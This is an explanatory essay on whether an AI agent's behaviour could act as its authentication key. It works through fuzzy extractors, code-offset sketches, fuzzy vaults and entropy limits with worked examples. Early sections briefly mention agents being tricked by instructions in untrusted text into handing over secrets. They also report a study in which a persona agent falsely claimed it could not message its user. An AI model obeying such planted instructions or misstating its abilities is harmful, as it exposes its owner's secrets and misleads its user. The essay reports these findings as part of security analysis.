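# Can an AI agent's behaviour serve as its key? Fuzzy extractors and authentication between agents

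## What it would mean for behaviour to be a key

Authentication is how one party to an exchange establishes that the other is who it claims to be. On computer networks it nearly always relies on a secret, such as a password or a cryptographic key, that only the genuine party holds. An AI agent is a language model together with the instructions, software, memory and tools that let it act on someone's behalf. Such agents have begun to need to authenticate one another. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) describes a shift from agents that work alone to agents that deal with one another, such as trading agents that negotiate on market platforms and personal assistants that schedule meetings for their owners, often in free-form text.

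Suppose a company's purchasing agent, A, receives a message with new bank details from something claiming to be B, the sales agent of a regular supplier. Before paying, A has to decide whether the sender really is B. The question is whether B's behaviour could settle this, much as an iris scan can for a person.

The usual solution uses a pair of numbers. B keeps one, the private key, secret and publishes the other, the public key. To check that it is talking to B, A sends a random number it has never used before, called the challenge. B computes a signature from the challenge and the private key, and A checks the signature against the public key. Only a holder of the private key can produce a signature that passes. An eavesdropper can't reuse a recorded exchange because the next challenge will be different. The *Glossary* of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls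 this a challenge-response protocol. It works as well between two programs as between a person and a bank.

Its weak point is that B has to store the private key somewhere. According to NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post on agent security, agents' keys and access tokens are often left unprotected in configuration files and logs. Ganesan (2026), in *Agent Authenticator*, points out that the model, the processes it starts and any malware on the same machine can read such secrets. The paper adds that agents routinely read untrusted text, some of which may contain instructions to hand the secrets over.

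The case for behaviour is that B would not need to store its key. If B could regenerate the key from its own behaviour whenever it needed it, and wipe it afterwards, a thief who copied the disk would find no key on it. Other methods offer this advantage too. Ganesan's own proposal, which has not yet been fully implemented, puts the private key in secure hardware that signs challenges and never releases the key.

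Another attraction of behaviour is that it would at least come from the agent itself. A valid signature shows only that someone controls the key. As *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) observes, a scripted program with no language model can use an authenticated agent's identity. But behaviour varies from one occasion to the next, and a key must stay the same, so the scheme would need a fuzzy extractor, a cryptographic construction that recovers one fixed key from measurements that differ slightly each time.

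### Authentication, identification and attestation

Authentication means checking whether an agent is B, identification means finding out which of several agents it is, and attestation means establishing what software a remote machine is running. It is easy to mistake evidence about one for evidence about another.

Identification, in its simplest form, compares a sample with every entry on a list and returns the nearest match. If a system picks the right agent out of ten 95% of the time, those ten agents evidently behave differently. But this doesn't show that the system would keep out an eleventh, since it always returns one of its ten names. Authentication has to be able to reject an agent, even one that is trying hard to be accepted. In the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) treat identification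 and authentication as separate problems and ask the public what strong authentication for an agent would consist of. They exclude external agents from untrusted sources, and therefore cases like that of A and B, from the project's first phase.

Attestation involves a third party, the verifier. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, describes a scheme in which the machine under examination produces evidence about its own state, typically software measurements signed by a protected component. The verifier appraises this evidence against a policy, and the party that wants to know about the machine acts on the result. Attestation could show A that the remote machine runs a particular, unmodified agent program, but it would not by itself show that the machine belongs to the supplier, because many other firms may run the same program.

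Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) argue in *AI Identity* that every current mechanism authenticates an agent's container (a token, a certificate, a running process) rather than its content (the model's weights, the system prompt and the intent behind the next action). Behaviour is interesting as a key partly because it depends on the content.

### Which B?

The name "B" covers several things. One is a model, a large file of numerical weights that turns text into more text. Another is the harness, the software that feeds the model its input, runs its tool calls and keeps its memory. *Agent Identity Evals* (2025) describes how the parts combine. A prompt describes the agent and its objectives. At each step the harness appends or condenses earlier output, may add records from a memory database, and passes the whole text to the model. The model's reply becomes the agent's next message or action.

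A could be trying to authenticate the model, the configured agent or the single running instance. Otsuka and colleagues make nearly the same distinctions. They treat two deployments of the same weights as having the same model-level identity, however differently the deployments act. A learns little by authenticating the model, because the supplier's agent and a fraudster's agent may both run on the same model, rented from the same company. A usually cares about the configured agent, which is the model plus its system prompt, harness, memory and tools. An instance is one running copy, and thousands of instances may share a configuration.

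Behaviour can't do much to separate instances. Two copies with the same weights, prompt, memory, settings and conversation so far draw their answers from the same probability distribution, so no number of questions will tell them apart. They become distinguishable only as their histories diverge. Even counting instances is awkward. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a home assistant that spawns seventeen copies of itself to fix a slow internet connection, and ask whether the result is one agent or eighteen. Philosophers draw finer distinctions, and *This Is So Claude!* (2026) reports six coherent framings of an AI self, including the weights, the instance, the character and the system with its scaffolding.

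These distinctions have practical consequences. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) investigates an incident in which a personal agent named Paul, running on Claude Opus 4.5, received a series of automated status checks. It then stopped answering as Paul, claimed that it could not message its user, and referred to Paul as someone else. Follow-up experiments removed the system-level text that anchored the persona. A single automated check could then tip an agent into identifying itself as the underlying harness. After ordinary conversation had resumed, only 1 of 18 agents without the anchor still spoke as the persona, compared with 17 of 17 that had kept it. Some of the agents that had lost the persona went on conversing normally. Such an agent might pass as Paul in a test based on small talk but would fail if asked who it was. Which result counts as the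 error depends on what the tester set out to authenticate.

### Taking a reading

A behavioural fingerprint is a pattern in what an agent outputs or does that distinguishes it from other agents. A reading is one measurement of that pattern, written as a string of bits or numbers. Suppose B's owner picks 200 questions that B could reasonably answer either way, puts them to B, and records each answer as a 0 or a 1. The first reading, taken under conditions the owner trusts, is the enrolment. Suppose B later answers 12 of the questions differently, while other agents typically differ from the enrolled reading on about 70. A threshold of 30 differences would then accept B and reject most other agents.

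The false accept rate is the share of impostors that get in, and the false reject rate is the share of genuine attempts that fail. A looser threshold lowers false rejects and raises false accepts, and a tighter one does the opposite. The two rates are equal at some threshold, and researchers often quote that value, the equal error rate, because it summarises a system's accuracy in one number. It can make a system sound more secure than it is, since an equal error rate of 5 per cent means that one impostor in twenty gets in at that threshold.

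Real systems don't usually operate there. For human biometrics, NIST requires a false match rate (its counterpart of the false accept rate) of 1 in 10,000 or better and recommends a false non-match rate below 5 per cent. It tolerates many more false non-matches because a genuine user can try again. Even at those rates, NIST allows biometrics only alongside a physical authenticator, partly because the false match rate doesn't account for active impersonation. Likewise, an experiment that compares B with other agents that aren't trying to pass for B doesn't measure how well the system resists deliberate impersonation.

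Otsuka and colleagues argue that behaviour "cannot be used as an identity signal" because an agent given the same prompt twice may act in materially different ways. That variation alone does not rule behaviour out. Two scans of one iris also differ, but biometric systems still work because scans of different eyes differ much more. Whether behaviour can identify B depends on how much B's behaviour varies compared with how much it differs from everyone else's, and that has to be measured. Their other observations, that anyone with the files can clone an agent and that changing an agent's configuration alters its behaviour, seem to me harder to answer.

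### How hard is the reading to guess?

An impostor who makes an effort will start with the likeliest reading. The right measure of resistance to that strategy is min-entropy, the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability of the likeliest value:

H_min(X) = −log₂ (max P(X = x))

A source with 1,000 equally likely values has a min-entropy of log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. If one value instead has probability 1/4 and the other 999 share the rest equally, the min-entropy falls to −log₂(1/4), which is 2 bits. There are still 1,000 possible values, and the more familiar Shannon entropy, which averages over all of them, is still about 8.3 bits. But an adversary who always guesses the most likely value succeeds one time in four.

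The same source shows why a false accept rate is a poor substitute for min-entropy. An impostor whose value was drawn at random from this distribution would match the genuine one about 6 per cent of the time. An experimenter who tested only random impostors would report that rate and miss the adversary who guesses the most likely value and succeeds 25 per cent of the time. Where a match means identical values, the random match rate shows only that the min-entropy is between half of −log₂(match rate) and the whole of it. Here that range is about 2 to 4 bits, and the true figure is at the bottom. If the impostors come from the same population as B, a false accept rate of 1 in 10,000 is compatible with anything from about 7 to about 13 bits, and at the low end the best single guess succeeds one time in a hundred. NIST calls for at least 112 bits of security strength behind a signed attestation.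 Low min-entropy can be tolerable if every guess has to go through A and failed attempts are limited. If an adversary can test guesses on its own machine, even 13 bits gives almost no protection, because it takes only about ten thousand tries.

A long reading of an agent's behaviour can still have little min-entropy. Suppose that one agent in eight on a network runs the same popular model with the same default instructions and gives the same reading. To an adversary who knows only that B is on the network, B's reading then has at most 3 bits of min-entropy, whether the string is 200 bits long or 200,000. Extra questions help only if their answers are hard to predict from the earlier answers. Min-entropy also depends on what the adversary knows. An adversary who learns which model B runs can rule out every reading that belongs to other models.

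### The three conditions

To work as a key, a single behaviour must have enough min-entropy, be secret from adversaries, and stay stable across updates. An agent's refusal to help with a bomb is stable, but nearly every agent shares it. Its memory of yesterday's negotiation may be hard to guess, but the harness may have dropped it by next month when condensing the agent's history.

Secrecy is a separate requirement from min-entropy, since a reading can be very hard to guess in advance and still be public. NIST states that "Biometric characteristics do not constitute secrets." Anyone can photograph a face. An agent is more exposed, because every message it sends reveals its behaviour. A face can still help to authenticate someone after it has been photographed, since a good sensor can check that a living person is in front of it. A sees only text, so a faithful imitation of B's text would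 work as well as B's own.

So B would need behaviour that an adversary cannot observe, or cannot reproduce on questions it has not seen before. That behaviour would have to come from B's private configuration, meaning whatever shapes the agent's conduct and is unknown to the adversary, such as a secret prompt, a memory or unpublished weights. This somewhat weakens the case for using behaviour as a key, because prompts and memories are files. A thief who copies them and can rent the same model can run the agent and regenerate the key. This takes more work than stealing a short string, which gives B some protection, but B still has to keep a secret on disk.

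Stability depends on how much an agent's behaviour drifts, meaning how much it changes lastingly rather than varies from one reading to the next. Companies replace models, owners edit prompts, and memory grows with use. Otsuka and colleagues call all the agent-level ingredients mutable, and these are what distinguish B from other agents on the same model. B could enrol again after each change, but A would then need another way to know that the agent enrolling was B, and the obvious one is a stored key.

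Very little published work addresses this question directly. *Binding Biometrics with AI Agent Identifiers for Delegation of Authority* (2026) applies fuzzy commitment, a close relative of the fuzzy extractor, to agents, but its noisy source is the human user's body, and its purpose is to prove that the user delegated authority to the agent. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) uses the agent's own behaviour to detect when someone has swapped the underlying model, but keeps a conventional cryptographic identity alongside it. Even the prior question of how to identify an autonomous agent "remains under-defined" (*VET Your Agent*, 2025). Anyone who wants an answer has to piece it together from work done for other reasons: theorems about noisy sources, programs that lock secrets behind software behaviour, attempts to unmask or copy models, and records of how those models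 change.

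## How a fuzzy extractor turns a noisy reading into a fixed key

Computers have long been able to check a secret without storing it. A server runs a user's password through a hash function and stores only the result. The function turns any input into a short string of fixed length and is very hard to reverse. When the user types the password again, the server hashes it and compares the two strings. A thief who copies the server's files gets only the hashes.

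The same method fails for behaviour because changing a single bit of a good hash function's input unpredictably changes about half the bits of its output. If B's owner hashed B's 200 answers at enrolment and B later answered 12 questions differently, the new hash would be no more similar to the old one than a stranger's would. In *A Fuzzy Commitment Scheme*, which goes back to a 1999 conference paper, Juels and Wattenberg (2013) describe the same difficulty with fingerprints, whose readings vary with how people place and press a finger on the reader.

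Many biometric systems handle this by storing the enrolled reading and measuring how much each new one differs from it. But a thief who copied the reading from B's disk could give the same answers to anyone who asked the same questions. Prabhakar, Xu and Saxena (2025) point out in *Model Inversion meets Cryptographic Fuzzy Extractors* that encrypting the stored reading doesn't solve the problem, because the system then has to store the encryption key. B needs a method that tolerates small differences without storing anything useful to a thief.

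### Gen and Rep

The standard formulation of the problem comes from Dodis, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2008), in *Fuzzy Extractors*, and login protocols such as *Efficient cross-domain multi-factor authentication* (2026) still use it. A fuzzy extractor is a pair of procedures. Gen ("generate") runs once, at enrolment. It takes the reading w and produces a key R together with helper data P, a string that B can store in the open. Rep ("reproduce") runs whenever B needs the key. It takes a new reading w′ and the helper data, and returns a key. In symbols,

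Gen(w) = (R, P), and Rep(w′, P) = R whenever dis(w, w′) ≤ t

where dis is the distance between two readings, such as the number of bits in which they differ, and t is the largest distance the designer has decided to tolerate. Beyond t the definition promises nothing, and Rep may fail or return a wrong key.

The guarantee also covers an adversary who has read P. For any probability distribution of readings with a min-entropy of at least m, R must be nearly uniform even given P, so every key of that length is almost equally likely. Closeness to uniform is measured by statistical distance, which is half the sum, over all values, of the absolute difference between their probabilities under two distributions. It equals the largest advantage any test could have in telling the distributions apart. A fuzzy extractor keeps this distance at or below a chosen ε, however much computing power the adversary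 has.

The definition assumes nothing about the distribution except its min-entropy, m. This is convenient because nobody knows how agents' behaviour is distributed. But the designer still has to supply m, and neither Gen nor Rep can check it.

All of the difficulty comes from making P, the helper data, public. A private P could simply contain the key (Itkis, Chandar et al., 2015, *Iris Biometric Security Challenges and Possible Solutions*). *Revisiting Fuzzy Signatures* (Katsumata, Matsuda et al., 2021) explains why designers should expect adversaries to have P. When users can log in from any terminal, the terminal downloads their helper data from a server, so whoever controls one terminal can collect every user's helper data.

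In the purchasing example, B's owner would run Gen on a trusted first reading and use R as the seed for a private and a public key. The owner would then give A the public key, store P and erase the rest. When A later sends a challenge, B answers the 200 questions again in private, runs Rep, rebuilds the private key, signs the challenge and erases the key. Juels and Wattenberg outline essentially this protocol for fingerprints.

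A then checks an ordinary signature and never sees B's behaviour, which serves only to rebuild the signing key. A could instead store P and a hash of R, ask B the questions directly and run Rep on the answers, which is how Dodis and colleagues would replace a password login. But A would then learn B's reading and could impersonate B to anyone else who relied on the same questions.

### Correcting the errors

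A fuzzy extractor usually has two parts. A secure sketch recovers the enrolled reading from the new one, and a randomness extractor then turns the enrolled reading into a key.

The sketch relies on an error-correcting code, which is a set of strings, called codewords, that differ from one another in several bits. If noise flips a few bits of a codeword, a decoder can still recover the original because the original is still the nearest codeword. For example, the three-bit repetition code has two codewords, 000 and 111. Its decoder takes a majority vote of the three bits, so it corrects any single error.

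B's reading will hardly ever be a codeword, so the code-offset construction picks a codeword at random and stores the difference between it and the reading. It computes the difference with XOR, which compares two strings bit by bit and writes 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree. XORing a string with the same second string twice restores the original string.

Say B answers three questions at enrolment and the answers give w = 101. B's software picks a random codeword, say c = 111, and stores

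s = w XOR c = 101 XOR 111 = 010

as the sketch. It then erases w and c. A month later B answers the third question differently, so w′ = 100. The software computes

w′ XOR s = 100 XOR 010 = 110

Because w′ differs from w in one place, this string differs from c in the same place. The majority vote turns 110 into 111, which is c, and one more XOR recovers the enrolled reading:

c XOR s = 111 XOR 010 = 101 = w

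If B had changed two answers and produced 110, the software would have computed 100, decoded it to 000 and returned 010, which is wrong in all three places. B would have found out only when A rejected its signature.

An adversary who sees s = 010 knows that w is either 010 (if c was 000) or 101 (if c was 111). If all eight readings were equally likely beforehand, the min-entropy of w falls from 3 bits to 1. An [n, k] code has 2^k codewords, each n bits long. With such a code, the offset narrows the reading to 2^k candidates, so a uniformly random reading keeps k of its n bits of min-entropy and loses n − k.

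A reading that isn't uniform may lose less entropy than this, or may lose all it has. Suppose the adversary already knows that w is either 000 or 101, with equal chances, so w has 1 bit of entropy. The sketch 010 rules out 000, so the adversary learns that w is 101. If the two possibilities were 010 and 101 instead, the adversary would learn nothing new from the same sketch. A designer rarely knows the distribution well enough to know which case applies, so the analysis allows for the full loss of n − k bits.

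For a linear code, in which the XOR of any two codewords is again a codeword, B can store parity bits called the syndrome instead of the longer offset. With the repetition code, the syndrome records whether the first two bits of the reading agree and whether the last two do. Dodis and colleagues show that the syndrome is equivalent to the offset. It is n − k bits long, so publishing it reduces the min-entropy of B's reading by at most n − k bits.

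### Extracting the key

The sketch lets B recover its enrolled reading exactly, but the reading can't serve as the key because some readings are more likely than others and the sketch reveals some information about B's reading. A randomness extractor therefore condenses the reading into a shorter, nearly uniform string, which serves as the key.

Dodis and colleagues use universal hashing for this. A public random seed x selects one function H_x from a large family. The chance that the selected function maps any two different readings to the same output is 2^−ℓ, where ℓ is the output length in bits. In one such family, the seed specifies a random selection of the reading's bits for each bit of the key, and the key bit records whether that selection contains an odd or an even number of 1s. Gen stores the sketch and the seed together as P = (s, x) and outputs R = H_x(w). Rep uses s to correct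 w′ to w and then applies the same function.

The safe length for R depends on how hard w is to guess for someone who has seen the sketch, and some sketches may disclose more than others. The right measure is average min-entropy:

H̃(W | S) = −log₂ E_s [ max_w P(W = w | S = s) ]

Here E_s is the average over all sketches. We average the adversary's chance of a correct guess first and then take the logarithm. Dodis and colleagues show why the order matters with the example of a 1,000-bit secret and a leaked string that half the time reveals the secret completely and half the time reveals nothing. Averaging the two min-entropies, 0 and 1,000, gives 500 bits, which sounds very secure, yet the adversary succeeds at least half the time. Averaging the chances first gives just under 1 bit.

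Write m̃ for the average min-entropy that remains after the sketch. A theorem called the leftover hash lemma states that the output of universal hashing lies within ½ √(2^(ℓ − m̃)) of uniform. Setting this equal to ε and solving for ℓ gives m̃ − 2 log₂(1/ε) + 2. Since m̃ is at least m − (n − k), B can safely extract a key of length

ℓ = m − (n − k) − 2 log₂(1/ε) + 2

rounded down to a whole number. Each halving of ε costs two bits of key.

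### The arithmetic for a 255-bit reading

For example, a fuzzy extractor could apply a BCH code, from a widely used family of error-correcting codes, to a 255-bit reading. Wambach (1993) showed in *The True Minimum Distance of Some Narrow-Sense BCH-Codes of Length 255* that any two codewords of the [255, 131] BCH code differ in at least 37 places, so the code can correct up to 18 errors. At B's assumed rate of 12 differences in 200 answers, a 255-bit reading would contain about 15 errors on average. If the errors were independent, about one genuine attempt in five would contain more than 18 and fail.

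The sketch reduces the source's entropy by up to 255 − 131 = 124 bits. With ε = 2^−40, or about one in a trillion, extraction removes another 78 bits. The source must therefore have more than 202 bits of entropy to guarantee a key of any length.

| Min-entropy of the reading | Left after the sketch | Length of the key |
|---|---|---|
| 255 bits (perfectly random) | 131 bits | 53 bits |
| 240 bits | 116 bits | 38 bits |
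| 200 bits | 76 bits | none |

An attacker with rented hardware could try every 38-bit key. Even a perfectly random reading yields less than half of the 112 bits that NIST asks for. Dodis and colleagues suggest an ε of 2^−80 for practical use, but with this code and that setting, even a perfectly random 255-bit reading would yield no key. With a longer code of the same proportions, the sketch removes about half a bit of min-entropy for every bit added to the reading, so a longer reading helps only if each added bit brings more min-entropy than that.

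A key length of "none" means that the theorem guarantees nothing, not that an adversary could guess the key. Some of the bits are lost to protect against adversaries with unlimited computing power. Prabhakar and colleagues note that many existing systems use an ordinary cryptographic hash for the extraction step. If we assume that this hash behaves as a perfectly random function, an adversary has to guess the reading itself, and the source with 200 bits still offers 76 bits of protection after the sketch.

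The same accounting has long been an obstacle for iris scans, which are among the best biometrics. *FiveEyes* (Demarest, Ahmad and colleagues, 2024) uses a 1,024-bit reading, and two scans of one eye differ in about 19% of the bits. Even an ideal code would need a 718-bit sketch to correct that many errors. This would leave 306 bits for the key if the reading's bits were independent coin flips. But they are correlated, and even optimistic statistical tests put the entropy of the whole reading below 250 bits, so no entropy is left for the key.

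Demarest and colleagues therefore used a different construction, which corrects no errors. It encrypts the same key hundreds of thousands of times, each under a different small subset of the bits, and relies on at least one subset being identical at the next scan. They estimated 65 bits of security when the system accepted 12% of genuine attempts, and 50 bits when it accepted 45%. *Fuzzy Extractors are Practical* (Shukla, Demarest and colleagues, 2025) presented a later system that, according to a talk by Chase and Shukla, reached 105 bits of entropy while accepting 92% of genuine attempts. So a source that fails the code-offset accounting may still be usable, though the alternative constructions need their own assumptions about how the bits behave.

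### Fuzzy commitment and the fuzzy vault

The code-offset sketch grew out of the fuzzy commitment of Juels and Wattenberg, in which the random codeword is itself the secret. To lock a codeword c under a reading x, one stores

F(c, x) = (h(c), x XOR c)

where h is a hash function. Their example uses ten bits in two blocks of five, with a majority vote in each block. The reading is 01010 10101, the codeword 00000 11111, and the offset therefore 01010 01010. A later reading of 11010 11101 contains two errors. XORing it with the offset gives 10000 10111, which decodes to 00000 11111. The hash of this string matches the stored one, so the software knows that it has recovered the right codeword.

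Juels and Wattenberg describe a code of length 511 that protects a 76-bit secret while correcting 85 errors, or almost 17% of the bits, without an extractor. This looks far less demanding than the accounting above, but their proof assumes that the reading is uniformly random. In the three-bit example, if the codeword is the key, an adversary who sees the offset 010 and suspects that the reading is 101 can infer that the key is probably 111. Juels and Wattenberg acknowledge that their theorem no longer holds for other distributions, and an extractor is the general remedy.

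Both constructions also need the bits in a fixed order. Some fingerprints are more naturally sets, such as the tools an agent tends to use or the phrases it favours, and sets have no order. *A Fuzzy Vault Scheme* (Juels and Sudan, 2013), an idea first published in 2002, handles sets by hiding the secret in a polynomial. In a toy version, the secret is the pair 3 and 5, which defines the line y = 3x + 5. B's set of habits, numbered from a public list, is {2, 4, 7, 9}. B computes the genuine points, which are the points on the line at those positions, (2, 11), (4, 17), (7, 26) and (9, 32). It then adds chaff, which here is five random points off the line, (1, 20), (3, 9), (5, 30), (6, 12) and (8, 15), and stores all nine points in a mixed order.

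Suppose B later shows the habits {2, 4, 7, 8}. It selects the points at those positions and gets three genuine points and one piece of chaff. Only one line passes through three of the four, so B recovers 3 and 5. Someone with a mostly different set selects mostly chaff and finds no such line. With so few points, an adversary could find the line by trial and error. A real vault uses a higher-degree polynomial and enough chaff that a great many false polynomials pass through as many points as the true one. Nothing in the vault identifies which polynomial is the true one.

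With t genuine points and a polynomial of degree less than k, the standard decoder succeeds if at least (k + t)/2 of the selected points are genuine. Juels and Sudan give the example of a film lover who locks her telephone number under 22 favourite films out of about 10,000. With k = 14, anyone who shares 18 of them can open the vault, and the provable security is roughly 43 bits. Raising k to 18 increases this to about 70 bits but requires 20 films in common. Dodis and colleagues later showed that the original vault reveals a lot about the set unless the vault is very large, and they designed smaller sketches for sets. One of these also works when the new set differs in size from the old. One of the software prototypes still uses the vault.

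The film lover wants strangers to open her vault, which limits how secure it can be. If she hopes to find even one match among six billion people, a well-informed guesser must have at least a one in six billion chance of guessing her set, so the vault has less than 33 bits of security. Juels and Sudan recommend that such vaults release only a password for an online exchange in which the owner can limit the number of attempts. An agent looking for any counterpart with similar habits would face a lower limit, because the population is much smaller. B would not face this limit, because it only has to recognise itself.

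### Writing behaviour as a string

Decades of research have gone into turning iris images into bits. For an agent, someone has to decide what to record and what counts as a small difference. The easiest case is a fixed set of yes-or-no questions like B's, where the difference can be measured by the number of changed answers, called the Hamming distance.

Logs of an agent's actions take more work. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026), which tries to verify which model drives a coding agent, puts agents through a fixed suite of tasks and converts their logs into measurements. Three harnesses record events in different formats, so the researchers map every event to a common role, such as inspecting a file, modifying a file, running a command that succeeds or fails, or communicating. They keep the order and outcomes of actions but discard model names, credentials, file paths and response times.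 Some of the resulting fields already resemble yes-or-no answers, such as whether an edit remains unverified or whether the agent investigated the cause of a temporary failure before retrying.

The sequence of actions itself could also serve as the reading, but Hamming distance suits it badly. Suppose an agent reads, edits, tests, reads, edits and tests, and on another occasion does the same after reading one extra file. Comparing the first six actions position by position gives five differences, although the behaviour hardly changed. Edit distance, the number of insertions and deletions needed to turn one sequence into the other, is only 1. One could also list every run of three consecutive actions and compare the lists as sets. The original sequence contains read-edit-test, edit-test-read and test-read-edit, and the extra step adds only read-read-edit. Dodis and colleagues give constructions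 for Hamming distance, edit distance and set difference. They also state that converting a reading from one distance to another is safe if close readings remain close and the converted reading keeps enough min-entropy.

Free text usually goes through an embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network computes so that similar texts get nearby lists. One simple way to turn these numbers into bits is to record whether each lies above or below its median across many agents. Each bit then splits the population evenly, but a small change in wording may flip a bit whose number is close to the median. One can also apply a fuzzy extractor to the numbers directly, as several designers have done for faces. These schemes divide the space of embeddings into cells, and the helper data records where in its cell the enrolled embedding lies. Prabhakar and colleagues found that this position reveals a lot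 about the embedding, because embeddings of one person often straddle the border between cells, which lets an adversary eliminate candidates. In one scheme, tested on faces from a dataset of about 10,000 people, the remaining entropy fell from 3.6 bits to 0.02. Their reconstruction attack recovered a usable face from the stored data more than 60% of the time. They name text as a possible extension of their work, and an encoding of an agent's prose could have the same weakness.

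Any encoding has to give nearly the same string each time the same agent repeats the same tasks. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026) surveys what can disturb a behavioural fingerprint: randomness in the model's choice of words, safety policies, prompt filters, differences in the system prompt or context window, and model drift. Repeating each question reduces the effect of the randomness. If B gives its usual answer to a question 94% of the time, the majority of three independent runs gives it about 99% of the time. Demarest and colleagues report a similar benefit from combining several scans of one eye, and an agent can easily answer the same question a hundred times. Repetition doesn't help if the system prompt has changed, because the change shifts all the runs together. The encoding software also has to stay the same. If B's owner replaces the network that computes the embeddings,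 B's readings change even if B behaves as before.

The bits must also be hard to predict from one another. Suppose the 255 questions test 85 dispositions, each through three wordings that always get the same answer. The reading then has at most 85 bits of min-entropy, while the sketch may disclose 124, so the formula gives no key. Encoding the answers differently cannot add min-entropy. According to Katsumata and colleagues, uncertainty about how much entropy the source has is usually one of the main obstacles to sound biometric systems.

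## What theory says about the limits

The min-entropy in the key-length formula measures how hard it is to guess B's enrolled reading exactly, but an adversary only needs a guess within distance t of it. Rep turns any such guess into the key, and anyone can run Rep because the helper data is public.

Fuller, Reyzin and Smith, in *When are Fuzzy Extractors Possible?*, introduced a measure of how hard it is to make a close guess, which they call fuzzy min-entropy:

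H_fuzz(W) = −log₂ ( max over w′ of P(dis(W, w′) ≤ t) )

The adversary looks for the string w′ that is most likely to lie within distance t of the enrolled reading, and H_fuzz is the negative logarithm of that likelihood. If t is zero, this is ordinary min-entropy.

The two measures can differ greatly. Suppose there are eight yes-or-no questions, and every agent answers "yes" to exactly one, with each of the eight equally likely. The reading has 3 bits of min-entropy. But if Rep tolerates one error, an adversary who submits eight "no" answers is always close enough, so the fuzzy min-entropy is zero. On a larger scale, suppose all agents on a popular model share 255 known default answers, and B's prompt changes 18 of them, chosen at random. There are about 2^90 such readings, so the min-entropy is about 90 bits. But with t = 18, the adversary can run Rep on the default answers and get the key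 on the first attempt.

Irises seem to be the opposite case. John Daugman's standard method turns an iris into 2,048 bits with an estimated 249 bits of entropy, about a quarter of the number needed to correct 205 errors. Yet any two different irises he compared differed in at least 548 bits. Two readings within 205 bits of the same guess can differ in at most 410 bits, so no single guess would have covered two of those irises. Fuller and colleagues take this as a sign that irises do have fuzzy min-entropy, although the usual formula can't show it.

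Fuzzy min-entropy limits the length of the key that any fuzzy extractor can produce. Fuller and colleagues prove that if the fuzzy min-entropy is m bits, and the failure rate and distance from uniform are both 2^−κ, where κ is the key's length in bits, then the key can be at most m + 2 bits long. In their proof, an attacker runs Rep on the best w′ and checks whether the result matches the key, which happens too often if the key is longer than m + 2 bits.

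As with exact matches, random impostors do no better than the best possible guess, so the fuzzy min-entropy is at most −log₂ of the false accept rate. For a false accept rate of 5%, that is about 4 bits.

*Cryptographic Authentication from the Iris*, by Simhadri, Steel and Fuller, uses a similar argument against several earlier iris systems. A system with a 40-bit key should show no false accepts until the dataset approaches 2^20 (about a million) people, and no published iris dataset is close to that size. Yet some teams reported both false accepts and a key of more than 40 bits for the same system. Another team claimed a 140-bit key but also calculated that a random iris would succeed with probability 2^−44. A group of 100 agents has 4,950 pairs, so one false accept among them would suggest a strength of roughly 12 bits.

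Itkis and colleagues say the problem arises partly because researchers have tuned biometrics for low match errors rather than strong keys.

### What the designer has to know

Whether fuzzy min-entropy is enough for a secure key depends on how well the designer knows the probability of each possible reading. Fuller and colleagues show that it is enough, apart from small losses, if the designer knows these probabilities exactly.

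In their construction, Gen stores a hash of the enrolled reading that is just long enough to distinguish it from the other possible readings nearby. Rep lists the possible readings within distance t of the new one and picks the one whose hash matches. The hash has to separate only readings that could occur, whereas an error-correcting code has to allow for every string within distance t, including strings that no agent would produce. If some readings are much likelier than others, Gen also records roughly how likely the enrolled one was, and Rep searches only among readings of similar probability.

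The resulting key has length

ℓ = H_fuzz − log₂ H₀ − log₂(1/δ) − 2 log₂(1/ε) + 1

where δ is the failure rate and H₀ is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible readings. Take the 255-bit source with 200 bits of min-entropy, which yielded no key with the BCH code, and suppose that its fuzzy min-entropy is 150 bits. With δ at about one in a thousand and ε at 2^−40, a designer who knew the distribution exactly could extract 150 − 8 − 10 − 80 + 1 = 53 bits. The catch is that the list of probabilities, and the search through it, may be far too large for any computer.

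A designer who knows only that the readings come from some distribution in a family may be unable to get any secure key. Fuller and colleagues construct a family of distributions, each with high fuzzy min-entropy, such that no single fuzzy extractor works for all of them. Each distribution consists of the strings that share one value of a particular hash function. The adversary knows the function and the value, but Gen receives only one reading, which is consistent with a great many of the distributions.

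The proof treats Rep, for any given helper data, as dividing all possible readings into regions, one for each key. To tolerate t errors, the enrolled reading must lie more than t away from the edge of its region. In a space of long strings nearly every point is close to an edge, so few candidates for the enrolled reading remain. The adversary discards those with the wrong hash value, which leaves many regions empty, and rules out the keys for those regions. Even a 3-bit key ends up more than 1/4 from uniform in statistical distance. This result covers fuzzy extractors that never fail on a close reading, and sources with up to about 0.18 bits of fuzzy min-entropy per bit of reading. A similar result for secure sketches covers sources with up to 0.5 bits per bit of reading and allows for occasional failures.

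Designing a separate extractor for each distribution doesn't help much. In *Impossibility of Efficient Information-Theoretic Fuzzy Extraction*, Fuller considers distributions over 2^k readings that have fuzzy min-entropy. For a quarter of them, the information about the distribution that any secure, error-free fuzzy extractor must contain grows exponentially with k, which makes the extractor too large to write down in practice.

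These results matter for agents because the adversary may well know more about the distribution than the designer does. Fuller and colleagues note that an adversary can keep studying a source long after the designer has fixed the construction. An adversary of B can rent the same models, try thousands of prompts and collect as many readings as it can pay for.

A designer can avoid the limits set by the impossibility proofs by using only sources with very high entropy, assuming that the source has some further structure, or assuming that the adversary's computing power is limited. Under the last assumption, fuzzy min-entropy is again enough in principle. The designer could write a program that contains w and the key, and outputs the key whenever its input is within distance t of w. The designer would then obfuscate the program, scrambling it so that people can run it but learn nothing else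 from it. *Reusable Fuzzy Extractors for Low-Entropy Distributions* (Canetti, Fuller and colleagues, 2020) describes such a construction as highly impractical and resting on very strong assumptions.

### Repeated enrolment and tampering

The original definition of a fuzzy extractor assumes that B enrols once and that nobody alters the helper data. Dodis and colleagues left repeated enrolment and altered helper data to later work.

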